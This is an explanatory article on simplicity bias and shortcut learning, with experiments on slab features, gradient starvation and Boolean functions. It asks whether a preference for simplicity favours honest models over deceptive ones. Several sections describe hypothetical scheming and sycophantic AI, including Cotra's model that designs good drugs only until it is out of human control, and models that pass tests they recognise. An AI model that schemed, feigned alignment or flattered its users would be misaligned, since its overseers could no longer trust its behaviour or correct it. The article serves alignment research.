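# Shortcut learning and whether a preference for simplicity favors honest AI

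## What simplicity bias and shortcut learning are

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on examples rather than writing the rule they want it to follow. They score its outputs, and an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the numbers step by step to improve the score. The result is a function from inputs to outputs that does well on the examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of this training procedure to produce simpler functions among those that fit the training data. Shortcut learning occurs when the resulting function does well in training by relying on a feature that only happened to accompany the right answer, and then fails when conditions change.

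Both ideas come from research on ordinary tasks such as recognizing objects in photographs. They matter to AI safety because some people hope that simplicity bias will make trained AI systems honest, since honesty looks like the simplest policy that fits good training data. People also worry that a system might behave well in training only to gain power later, a possibility that *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines at length. Shortcut experiments seem relevant to both the hope and the worry because they show networks learning a simple solution that nobody intended.

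### Many functions fit the same data

Many different functions can fit the same training set. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) discuss a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions give wrong sums for nearly all other problems. Networks trained on this task nevertheless generalize to problems outside the training set, which the 992 examples alone cannot explain.

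The rest of the explanation is inductive bias, which Carlsmith defines roughly as whatever, apart from the observed data, makes a learning process favor one solution over another. A strong enough bias can even favor a function that fits the data slightly worse, just as scientists sometimes keep a simpler theory despite its poorer fit. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces inductive bias to four sources: the architecture (how the network's units connect), the training data, the loss function (the formula that scores the outputs) and the optimization algorithm. This list is broader than Carlsmith's definition because it includes the data. The narrower sense is the useful one for the dispute about honesty, which concerns the choice among solutions that the data can't rule out.

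Simplicity bias is one component of inductive bias, and many researchers cite it to explain why networks generalize at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) complain that these explanations leave "simple" vague. As a first approximation, a simple function is one with a short description. For example, "add the two numbers" is a much shorter description than a list of a hundred million arbitrary sums.

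### The color-and-shape example

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger illustrates this point with colored shapes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk on AI systems that feign good behavior. He credits the example to another researcher, Ajeya Cotra.

Suppose a network is trained only on blue squares, labeled class A, and red circles, labeled class B. It could learn to sort by color or by shape, since both predict the class in every training example. The two rules give different answers on red squares and blue circles. A network that learned color puts red squares in class B, while one that learned shape puts them in class A. Even if only these four kinds of object exist, four rules fit the training labels equally well: sort by color, sort by shape, answer A for everything except red circles, or answer B for everything except blue squares.

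Hubinger's claim that networks always go by color is a little strong. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured this choice with a version of the test in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained networks on images in which several features all agreed with the label, then graded each network on every combination of features, once with color as the right answer, once with shape, and so on. With three classes, a network that goes purely by color scores 100 percent when color is the right answer and 33.3 percent, the same as guessing, when shape is. Color was by far the preferred cue in all three kinds of network they tried, but one kind also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation.

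Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* gives an example with invented objects called "thneebs". People who have seen a few red thneebs expect the next one to have the same shape, while a network usually expects it to have the same color. Cotra says nobody really knows why SGD finds color more easily. But she explains that once SGD has found a perfect redness detector, the network makes no more mistakes on the training images, so there is little pressure to find the shape detector. She adds that the network starts from different assumptions than people do, which is not a logical error, since there is no proof that the human assumptions are correct.

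Suppose the designers in this example wanted a shape detector. Sorting by shape is then the intended solution, the rule they want the model to learn, which also works outside the training conditions. Color is a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it, and sorting by color is the shortcut. The arrival of red squares is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later given. If the designers had wanted a color detector, the same network would have learned the intended solution, and shape would have been the spurious feature.

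Geirhos and colleagues reach their general definition of a shortcut by narrowing down the set of all possible decision rules. Only some rules get the training examples right, and some of those overfit, meaning they fail on fresh examples from the same source. The rules that also work on fresh examples include both the shortcuts and the intended solution, and only data that differ systematically from the training data can separate them. A shortcut is therefore a rule that does well on standard benchmarks, which mostly use fresh examples from the same source, but does not carry over to more demanding conditions.

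"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could classify these images by shape, location, or number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data.

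Such a network can still generalize: the color detector generalizes to red squares, but by color rather than by shape, as its designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe this as a failure to generalize in the intended direction.

### Wrong feature, wrong goal, ulterior motive

A network that sorts colored shapes has no goals, but some AI systems may come to pursue them. Those systems can go wrong in more ways than by relying on the wrong feature.

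Real classifiers can also use the wrong feature, as the color detector does. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Explaining the classifier's behavior doesn't require ascribing a goal to it.

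A system that acts can fail by pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger illustrates this with an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a gold coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right. Going right was a proxy goal, which is a goal that earns reward in training because it usually coincides with the intended one. The case closely parallels the example of color and shape, and the remedy is similar, at least in a game, where the designers can move the coin.

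A deceptive model, or schemer, behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it expects to pursue later. Cotra describes how one might arise from a proxy goal, using the example of a model trained to design helpful drugs. Early on, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model acquires a drive to understand those subjects. Later it learns enough to understand that it is in training and that its trainers want something else. If it openly followed its drive, further training would remove that drive. So it designs the best drugs it can until it is out of human control, and then turns to studying physics. Unlike this model, the color detector contains no representation of anyone's intentions.

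A model can also be dishonest without any such plan. Hubinger distinguishes planned deception from plain dishonesty, as when a language model reproduces a bug that human programmers often make, even though it could in some sense write correct code. Cotra's analogy is an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. A sycophantic model says false things when they win approval, without any further plan. In the terms above, it pursues the wrong goal, human approval, so a preference for simplicity would produce an honest model only if it selected against sycophants as well as schemers.

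### Why good behavior in training cannot settle the matter

The child in Cotra's analogy can only watch how the applicants behave, and a competent schemer behaves during the trial exactly as a saint would. Hubinger makes the same point about models. During training, a deceptive model tries to look as though it is doing the right thing, so its outputs match those of a model that really is trying to do the right thing. The training score depends on outputs, so if the two models' outputs match on every training example, their scores match too, and neither outputs nor scores distinguish them. As with the blue squares and red circles, an argument that training will produce the honest model must therefore appeal to inductive bias, not just fit to the data.

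Deception is harder to test for than an ordinary shortcut. A tester can find out whether a network uses color or shape by painting a square red, but a deceptive model that recognizes a test will pass it. The shift that would expose the model is a real chance to act on its own goal, which is dangerous to offer as an experiment. Carlsmith therefore expects schemers to be quite difficult to detect, especially without interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal computations.

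The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, however, treats behavior as direct evidence about motives. It points out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and that they rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. This seems to be good evidence against the cruder versions of the worry, in which hidden motives would soon show up in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence against the possibility of a model that acts on its own goal only when it expects to succeed, because everyday use would look uneventful whether or not the model had such a goal.

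The exact tie in training scores is also an idealization. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning to get from its long-term goal to the conclusion that behaving well is useful, which may lower its performance. Before a model understands its own situation, training also penalizes a schemer's goal whenever that goal leads it to give up reward. To the extent that such differences in score exist, they partly determine which model training selects. Simplicity can also affect the score. In Carlsmith's example, a model with a simpler goal needs fewer parameters to store it and can use the rest to earn more reward. He separates this from the case in which SGD favors simplicity as a criterion in addition to reward. People who hope that simplicity will favor honesty usually rely on the second case, since they suppose that several policies fit the data and that the simplest of them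 wins.

### The question about honesty

Applying the example to honesty requires deciding which model corresponds to color. Cotra reports that optimists expect a model that simply answers every question honestly to be the easiest for SGD to find, like the redness detector. Pessimists expect the easiest model to be a schemer and see the saint as the unnatural option, like the shape detector. The colored-shape experiments can't settle the disagreement, because they compare two visual features, neither of which corresponds to honesty or deception.

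It is an open question how the shortcut evidence affects the hope that a preference for simplicity selects honesty. It might undermine that hope without showing what simplicity selects instead. Cotra's thneebs example illustrates this by showing that what SGD finds easily need not be what people had in mind. Shah and colleagues provide supporting evidence that classifiers sometimes rely on the simplest feature alone. The shortcut evidence might instead support the opposite expectation, that simplicity selects deception. Hubinger argues for this view from the colored shapes, claiming that for a sufficiently complex training objective, the deceptive model is the simplest of those that do well.

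Or it might do neither. Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goals probably can be simpler in some sense, but he gives arguments from simplicity little independent weight. He estimates about a 25 percent chance of scheming in a goal-directed, situationally aware model trained by baseline methods, mainly for other reasons. Belrose and Pope also reject the argument that simplicity favors scheming, partly because "simplicity" is so ambiguous, and they are much more hopeful than Carlsmith. They think deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want, and that the current evidence about inductive bias points against scheming.

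## The case that simplicity favors the intended solution

Neural networks generalize even when they have far more parameters than training examples. Researchers at Oxford have argued since 2018 that a preference for simple functions explains this, and that the preference comes from the network's structure and exists before training. If they are right, and if honesty is the simple way to answer questions, training should tend to produce honest models.

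### From parameters to functions

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) start from what they call the parameter-function map. It takes each setting of a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings can give the same function, and a randomly chosen setting is more likely to give a function that many settings produce than one that few produce.

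Parameter settings can be spread unevenly across functions, as a network small enough to enumerate by hand shows. The network is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies the inputs by two weights, adds a third number, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. Twelve of them give the function that always outputs 0, and four give the function that always outputs 1. The other eleven each give a different function, such as AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. More than half of the settings therefore give a function that ignores its inputs, although only two of the 16 possible functions do so.

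Suppose the training data require the unit to output 0 on the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 0). Four functions fit these data, and 15 settings produce one of those four. Twelve of the 15 settings give the function that always outputs 0, so a setting drawn at random from the 15 will yield that function 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the four functions were equally likely.

Nobody can count the settings of a realistic network. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead use an inequality from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Write P(f) for the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) for the complexity of f in bits. Then

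P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, every additional bit of complexity halves the ceiling on the probability, and a function that takes 20 more bits to describe has a ceiling about a million times lower. The inequality applies to maps that are simple compared with their outputs and that send many settings to the same function. It doesn't prove that any particular map is biased, only that a bias, if there is one, will take this form.

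The researchers tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and a single yes-or-no output. Seven inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the network's parameters and recorded how often each function appeared. Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so they estimated it with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of the function's outputs. All the frequent functions had low complexity. The curve that best fit the frequencies implies that the most and least probable functions differ by about 39 orders of magnitude, though this extrapolates far beyond what ten billion samples can show directly.

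Training does not draw parameters at random, so the result bears on trained networks only if SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would among the parameter settings that fit the data. On the small network, two variants of SGD found functions at frequencies close to those from an approximation of such sampling, with some scatter, but plain SGD never fit the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this promising evidence and say the question needs much further work.

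### What happens when the preference weakens

Simplicity might accompany good performance without causing it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by varying how strongly networks prefer simple functions. In networks that use the tanh activation function, this preference depends on how widely the initial parameters are spread around zero. A spread of 1 gives a strong preference, and a spread of 8 gives a weaker one.

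Starting from 1,000 random initial settings, they trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The network with the strong preference for simplicity did much better than the one with the weaker preference when the target function was simple, but its advantage shrank as the target grew more complex. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

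Even with the weaker preference, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about a thousand times as many functions of complexity 30 as of complexity 20. If each of the more complex functions is also a thousand times less probable, the two groups are equally probable. But if the probability of a single function falls only half as fast, by a factor of 2^5, each complex function is only 32 times less probable, and the complex group as a whole is 32 times more probable. In the network with the strong preference, the growth in the number of functions and the fall in their individual probability nearly cancelled. Before training, that network was about equally likely to compute a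 function at any level of complexity, so the data determined how complex a function it learned.

The researchers could also predict what training would find. By Bayes' rule, a function that gets any training example wrong drops to zero probability, and the remaining functions keep their relative probabilities, as in the example with 15 settings above. These predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks across several targets and training set sizes. As the training set grew, training found functions whose complexity was closer to the target's. Results on handwritten digits and small photographs followed a similar pattern, but those networks were too big for the full calculation, so the argument for them relies on this similarity.

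This is good evidence that simplicity bias explains why ordinary classifiers generalize. It is weaker evidence about current language models. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the untrained network's simplicity bias.

### A preference that data can overrule

The position paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains why a strong preference for simplicity need not stop a network from learning a complicated intended rule. It distinguishes hard restrictions, which remove some solutions from consideration, from soft inductive biases, which rank solutions without excluding any.

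Wilson's running example is a high-order polynomial in x. Training minimizes the misfit to the data plus a penalty, the sum of γ^j w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ set to 2, a coefficient on x^10 is penalized 512 times as heavily as an equal one on x. If the data lie on a straight line, training settles on that line. If they don't, it uses higher powers only as far as the fit requires. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of order 15 with unpenalized ones of orders 15 and 2. On three problems of different complexity, the penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both others at every training set size.

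Wilson also gives a guarantee that follows from much older theory. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained model, given its architecture. Take a million examples and a confidence of 99 percent. If 10,000 bits suffice to describe the model, its expected error exceeds its training error by at most about 6 percentage points. If the description takes a million bits, the margin grows to 59 points and the guarantee is nearly worthless. The number of parameters does not appear, so a huge network can have a strong guarantee as long as it compresses well. Wilson calls a large space of hypotheses with a preference for simple ones "a provably useful recipe for good performance". He does not claim that deep learning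 is fully understood.

### The overfitting parallel

People who expect deception often argue from the number of possible goals. A great many goals would give a model an ulterior reason to behave well in training, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well for the intended reason. They conclude that we should expect SGD to select a model with ulterior goals, called a schemer, unless something favors the alternatives.

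*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that the same kind of argument wrongly predicts that neural networks will overfit. A network that generalizes must compute fairly specific outputs on new inputs, whereas one that merely fits its training set can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more possible networks that overfit than networks that generalize, so by this reasoning SGD should select one that overfits. For four-digit addition, the share of functions fitting the training data that also get more than half of the new problems right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero, yet the trained networks generalize. The same reasoning implies that wider networks, which can express more functions, should generalize worse, but in practice they usually generalize better.

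Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that real networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on a set of held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 percent, even though many of the poisoned solutions lay close to the path that SGD took through parameter space.

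Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to each possible outcome when there is no reason to favor any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but it also has a continuous range of orientations, and if these were equally probable it would often come to rest on a corner. Without the principle, the step from "more numerous" to "more probable" has no support. They conclude that people should assign a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less to scheming emerging spontaneously.

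Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, which holds only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He defends it with the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think he quite likely chose a Chinese restaurant. Suppose they then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. Counting the options would have suggested the wrong answer about his leisure, but it is hard to see why that should greatly change their guess about his dinner. Carlsmith thinks it would likewise have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained a large network.

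The success of deep learning could also be direct evidence against scheming, if networks generalize because SGD favors models with some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asks what that property is. The obvious candidate is simplicity, and the argument then depends on whether schemers are less simple than other models. Behaving the same on training data and new data doesn't distinguish schemers without more argument, since a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

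A repaired counting argument would have to count parameter settings instead of functions. In the 27-setting network, counting functions gave the constant function a 25 percent chance, while counting settings gave it 80 percent. Commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* make a similar correction, saying that simpler functions have more parameter settings and that one should weight goals by their simplicity. Such a count predicts that networks generalize, so the overfitting parallel does not refute it. But nobody knows how to do the count for a large model, because it requires estimating how much of the parameter space belongs to honest models and how much to deceptive ones. The parallel therefore seems to refute a count that treats every solution as equally probable. It doesn't by itself justify putting the probability of scheming anywhere near 0.1 percent, because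 the failure of one argument for expecting scheming is not evidence that scheming is rare.

Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, aimed at the claim that schemers are simpler. A network trained to do sums could overfit by outputting a constant everywhere outside the training set, which sounds simpler than doing the sums correctly, but networks don't do this. Carlsmith finds the parody unconvincing because fitting the training data and then switching to an unrelated function is intuitively not simple. He seems right. A rule with an exception usually takes longer to describe than the rule alone, because the description has to specify where the exception begins. But his answer also supports the hopeful side, because a deceptive model behaves well only until conditions change, which looks a lot like a rule with an exception.

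### From simple functions to honest answers

Suppose developers train a system to trade stocks and answer questions about the world, but grade its answers only on questions that people can answer reliably. The system then buys a stock because it expects a merger. That expectation must already exist somewhere inside the system, since it guided the purchase, so an honest answer requires only some way of translating it into English. "Answer as well as you can" is a single short rule that covers every question, including ungraded ones. It would score well on good training data, so a procedure that favors simple functions might well find it. Cotra's optimists expect this, and the hope appears to be common among machine-learning researchers.

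A deceptive model seems to need everything the honest model needs and more. It must know about the merger to trade well. It must also have a goal of its own, a way of recognizing when good behavior serves that goal, and the reasoning that connects the two. And it has to keep track of both the truth and the story it has told. If all this took 20 more bits to describe, the inequality above, with a equal to 1, would make its upper bound about a million times lower than the honest model's. Nobody has measured the actual number of bits, but even a modest difference in description length could decide which model simplicity favors.

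Belrose and Pope also argue against scheming from research on neural networks. Deep networks behave in some ways like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape.

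Both considerations have some weight, but perhaps not very much. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can carry out far more steps than a single pass through the network allows. Any competent language model must also already respond sharply to small changes in its input, such as the addition of "not" to a question.

Carlsmith takes scheming seriously, but he thinks the extra reasoning it requires counts against it more than simpler goals would count in its favor. How much the extra reasoning matters depends on what the model can already do. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* grants that deception takes more computation than honesty but thinks this might be only tiny evidence against deception. The worry is about powerful systems that can already plan and deceive, where training has overcome whatever made those abilities improbable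 at the start. A model that can negotiate a contract or write a convincing villain has already learned most of the necessary skills for ordinary tasks, so the only relevant addition is the reasoning needed to use them against its developers. That addition could be small enough for a simpler goal, or some other simplification, to offset it.

The comparison also leaves out the sycophant. Its rule, "say what a person would say", may be as short as the intended rule, "answer as well as you can". Even a large penalty on the machinery needed for scheming would not favor one of these rules over the other.

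### New examples and new conditions

Mingard and colleagues test generalization on examples from the same distribution as their training data, and Wilson's guarantee concerns the average error on further examples of the same kind. A deceptive model that answers correctly whenever someone can check has a low error by this standard, and so does a color detector as long as every square is blue. If either has a short description, the guarantee applies to it as much as to the intended solution. Honesty matters most under different conditions, when people rely on answers they cannot check.

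Belrose and Pope cite John Miller and colleagues, who found across many tasks that performance in training predicts performance on test data well, even when the test data look fairly different from the training data. This gives some reason to expect good behavior to carry over to new conditions. It is weaker evidence that a model will be honest about things people can't check, because such tests need correct answers to grade against.

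Simplicity bias can itself cause errors under new conditions. Suppose the designers wanted the 27-setting network to compute AND. The two training examples fit AND, but a random setting that fits them will most often output 0 on every input, including (1, 1), where AND requires a 1. Similarly, Mingard and colleagues found that their network with the strong preference for simplicity most often learned a function simpler than the target.

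More data fixed the problem in their experiments. They chose the training inputs from all 128 combinations, so a larger sample was likely to include some on which the simpler function gave the wrong output. But a set of questions that people can grade, however large, will leave out the questions that people can't answer, and two rules that differ only on those questions will fit the set equally well.

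*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts Occam's razor as a sensible general policy but recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. Vision and similar abilities took evolution millions of years, so it seems implausible that they have trivial solutions. When a very simple system appears to succeed at such a task, even on held-out test data, it is probably relying on a shortcut.

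A defender of the hopeful view can answer that honesty is not a hard problem in this sense. The trading system already has to do the difficult work of predicting whether two companies will merge, and reporting its conclusion might add very little complexity. This is probably the best reason to think that honest answering is simple. It requires a short translation from the system's internal representations into human language, and the experiments on Boolean functions and photographs did not test whether one exists.

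## The case from shortcut experiments

The networks in the Boolean experiments had a single target function to recover. Shah and colleagues instead built data sets in which several features each predict the label, some of them simpler than others, and measured which features a trained network used. It nearly always used the simplest one and ignored the rest. If this happens more widely, a network can learn an unintended solution even when it could have learned the intended one from the same data.

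### Linear features and slabs

Each example in the main experiments is a list of 50 numbers with a positive or negative label. One number, the linear feature, lies between 0.1 and 1 in positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 in negative ones, so one cut at zero separates the classes. The others are "slab" features, whose values fall into bands that alternate between the classes. In a three-slab feature, the negative examples lie in the middle band and the positive ones on either side, so separating them takes two cuts. A five-slab feature takes four cuts and a seven-slab feature takes six.

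Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. A decision boundary is the line or surface where a classifier's answer changes. By this definition, a linear feature is simpler than a five-slab feature, which is simpler than a seven-slab one. The complexity measures behind the hopeful case rank whole functions instead of single features.

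To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of them by replacing their values in each example with those from another example chosen at random. The values stayed realistic but no longer had any connection with the label. If the network's performance then falls to chance, it relied on the scrambled features, and if its performance doesn't change, it ignored them. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 if the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 if it guesses.

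On data with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, scrambling the linear feature lowered the AUC from 1.0 to about 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.0. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, including a wide fully connected network when the data had 249 complex features and one simple one. Scrambling the slab features also barely changed the networks' raw outputs, so a monitor that uses a network's confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs would not have detected that nearly all the features were scrambled.

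The networks could learn the slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 percent accuracy using slabs alone. Whether networks use a feature also depends on which other features are available. They ignored five-slab features when there was a linear feature, but relied solely on a five-slab feature when the other 49 features had seven slabs.

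The researchers found the same pattern in images. They placed a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit zero with a photograph of a car, and the other paired the digit one with a photograph of a truck. Four well-known image networks learned to classify these pairs perfectly. Scrambling the digits lowered their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53, while scrambling the photographs left it at 1.0. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4 percent accuracy with only the photographs, so it could have learned a great deal from the photographs it ignored. Other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

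### A simple feature can beat a better one

A network that has learned to read the digits perfectly gains nothing in training from the photographs, but it might use a complex feature that is more accurate than the simple one. Shah and colleagues tested this by making the linear feature noisy. In 10 percent of examples, its value fell in a middle zone that carried no information about the label, so a rule using only that feature could be right at most 95 percent of the time. Each of the 49 seven-slab features still predicted the label perfectly, and networks trained on those alone reached 100 percent accuracy.

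When the noisy linear feature was present, networks of six sizes scored between 94.0 and 94.9 percent on new data. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. The researchers picked the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each network, so a badly chosen learning rate is an unlikely explanation. They note that this doesn't rule out the possibility that some variant of SGD could do better.

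The networks in this experiment scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent on the training data. A linear rule gets about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples wrong, so the networks must have memorized many of the ambiguous examples to score that high. A linear rule plus a list of 2,000 exceptions almost certainly takes longer to describe than one rule with seven bands. SGD therefore seems to have learned the simplest feature first and then memorized exceptions to it, rather than finding the simplest function that fits all the data. The hopeful case usually assumes that the preference for simplicity applies to whole functions.

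Shah and colleagues also prove a version of their result for networks with one hidden layer. In their theorem, the inputs contain one linear feature, one three-slab feature and random noise everywhere else. Either feature predicts the label perfectly. They prove that, with high probability, gradient descent soon produces a network that has very low error on new data and relies almost entirely on the linear feature. With d inputs, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 when d is 10,000. The slab weights hardly move from their random starting values.

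A likely reason is that the three-slab feature averages zero in both classes. At the start of training, raising a weight on it helps about as many positive examples as it hurts, so training gets no clear signal to change that weight. A network that kept both classes as far as possible from its decision boundary would weight the two features equally and resist small disturbances better. The theorem shows that training doesn't find that network in this setting. It covers only a short period of training with a particular loss and starting point, so the evidence about longer training comes from the experiments.

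### Attempts to change the outcome

Changing the optimizer, the activation function or the scale of the starting parameters did not make the networks use the complex features. Neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Ensembles, which combine the answers of several separately trained networks, did no better. In one test where the linear feature was right 75 percent of the time, single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all scored about 75 percent, because every network relied on that feature and made the same mistakes. Ensembles did help when all the features were equally simple, because different networks then happened to learn different features.

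Adversarial training uses examples altered slightly to cause mistakes. It made the networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still ignored the complex ones.

The starting point mattered more. The researchers trained a network on slab features alone, then continued training it on data that included a linear feature. The network still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When they started from parameters halfway between those of the slab-trained network and a random one, the final network used only the linear feature. A good starting point can therefore weaken the preference for the simple feature, but later training may undo much of the benefit.

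Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. If so, an extreme preference for simple features would explain why networks often fail when conditions change. They present this as a conjecture because they designed their data to contain features that differ greatly in simplicity, and the features in most natural data sets don't divide so clearly.

### Gradient starvation

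Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more exact counterpart to Cotra's remark that a perfect redness detector leaves little pressure to find the shape detector. They analyze networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification. With two classes, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network assigns 50 percent, this factor is 0.5. Once it has learned to use color well enough to assign 99 percent, the factor is 0.01. The example still contains a shape, but because the network already classifies it by color, the gradient that would teach the network about shape is fifty times smaller. Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation.

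They prove that it occurs in a simplified model of a very wide network with two features that overlap in the same examples. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. "Strength" here means roughly how prominent a feature is in the untrained network's response to the training data. The theorem explains why the first feature learned can block others, but it doesn't establish that this feature will always be the simplest, because a strong feature need not have the shortest description.

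A small change in the data can alter which features a network uses. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two sets of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the sets, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate them with a narrow margin. The network now relied on horizontal position and largely ignored vertical position, even though this put its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training and several common forms of regularization didn't fix this.

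The researchers also had the network sort photographs of celebrities into blond and dark-haired people. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images, or less than 1 percent, so gender was a good but imperfect clue to hair color. The network was right 94.6 percent of the time on average but only 40.4 percent of the time for blond men. This test is closer to ordinary practice than the slab experiments, and its training data did include examples that contradicted the shortcut.

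Another of their experiments used colored digits, with low digits in one class and high digits in the other. Color agreed with the label in 80 or 90 percent of the training images. Shape could give at most 75 percent accuracy because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. On test images where color usually pointed to the wrong class, the network scored 23.7 percent, against 73.0 percent for one trained on gray images. But color predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the first network could have relied on it as much for its accuracy as for its simplicity. The experiment is a better test of the mechanism. A penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming too confident and so preserves the gradient, raised the test score to 68.4 percent. The researchers used the test conditions to tune this penalty and the rival methods, which probably inflated the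 result.

The mechanism can also be useful. If the test data share the feature that dominates the training data, a network that never learns the weaker features is less likely to overfit to them. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore treat gradient starvation as one explanation for the good generalization that the hopeful case relies on. The same tendency helps or harms depending on whether the dominant feature still predicts the label, so the shortcut experiments don't reveal a separate defect that better training could remove while leaving simplicity bias unchanged.

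They illustrate the harmful case with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could get a perfect training score by learning either to play chess or to follow the arrows, and it will typically learn to follow the arrows. They think learning about the arrows is harmful only because the network then has no reason to learn chess, although the book contains the information it would need.

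### When networks do use complex features

A network can still learn a complex feature when a simple one doesn't fully determine the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, joined digits and photographs as Shah and colleagues had done, but paired each digit with two kinds of photograph and made the photograph determine the label. For example, a one could appear with a car or a cat. The digit narrowed the label to two possibilities, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

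Du then tested the network on combinations that had not occurred in training. When the image contained a one, the network answered "car" or "cat" 99.7 percent of the time, whatever the photograph showed. When a one appeared with a dog, it answered "cat" 99 percent of the time. Overall it named the right object in only 49.2 percent of images but distinguished animals from vehicles in 96.8 percent. It behaved like a decision tree that first uses the digit to narrow the labels and then picks the remaining label that best matches the photograph.

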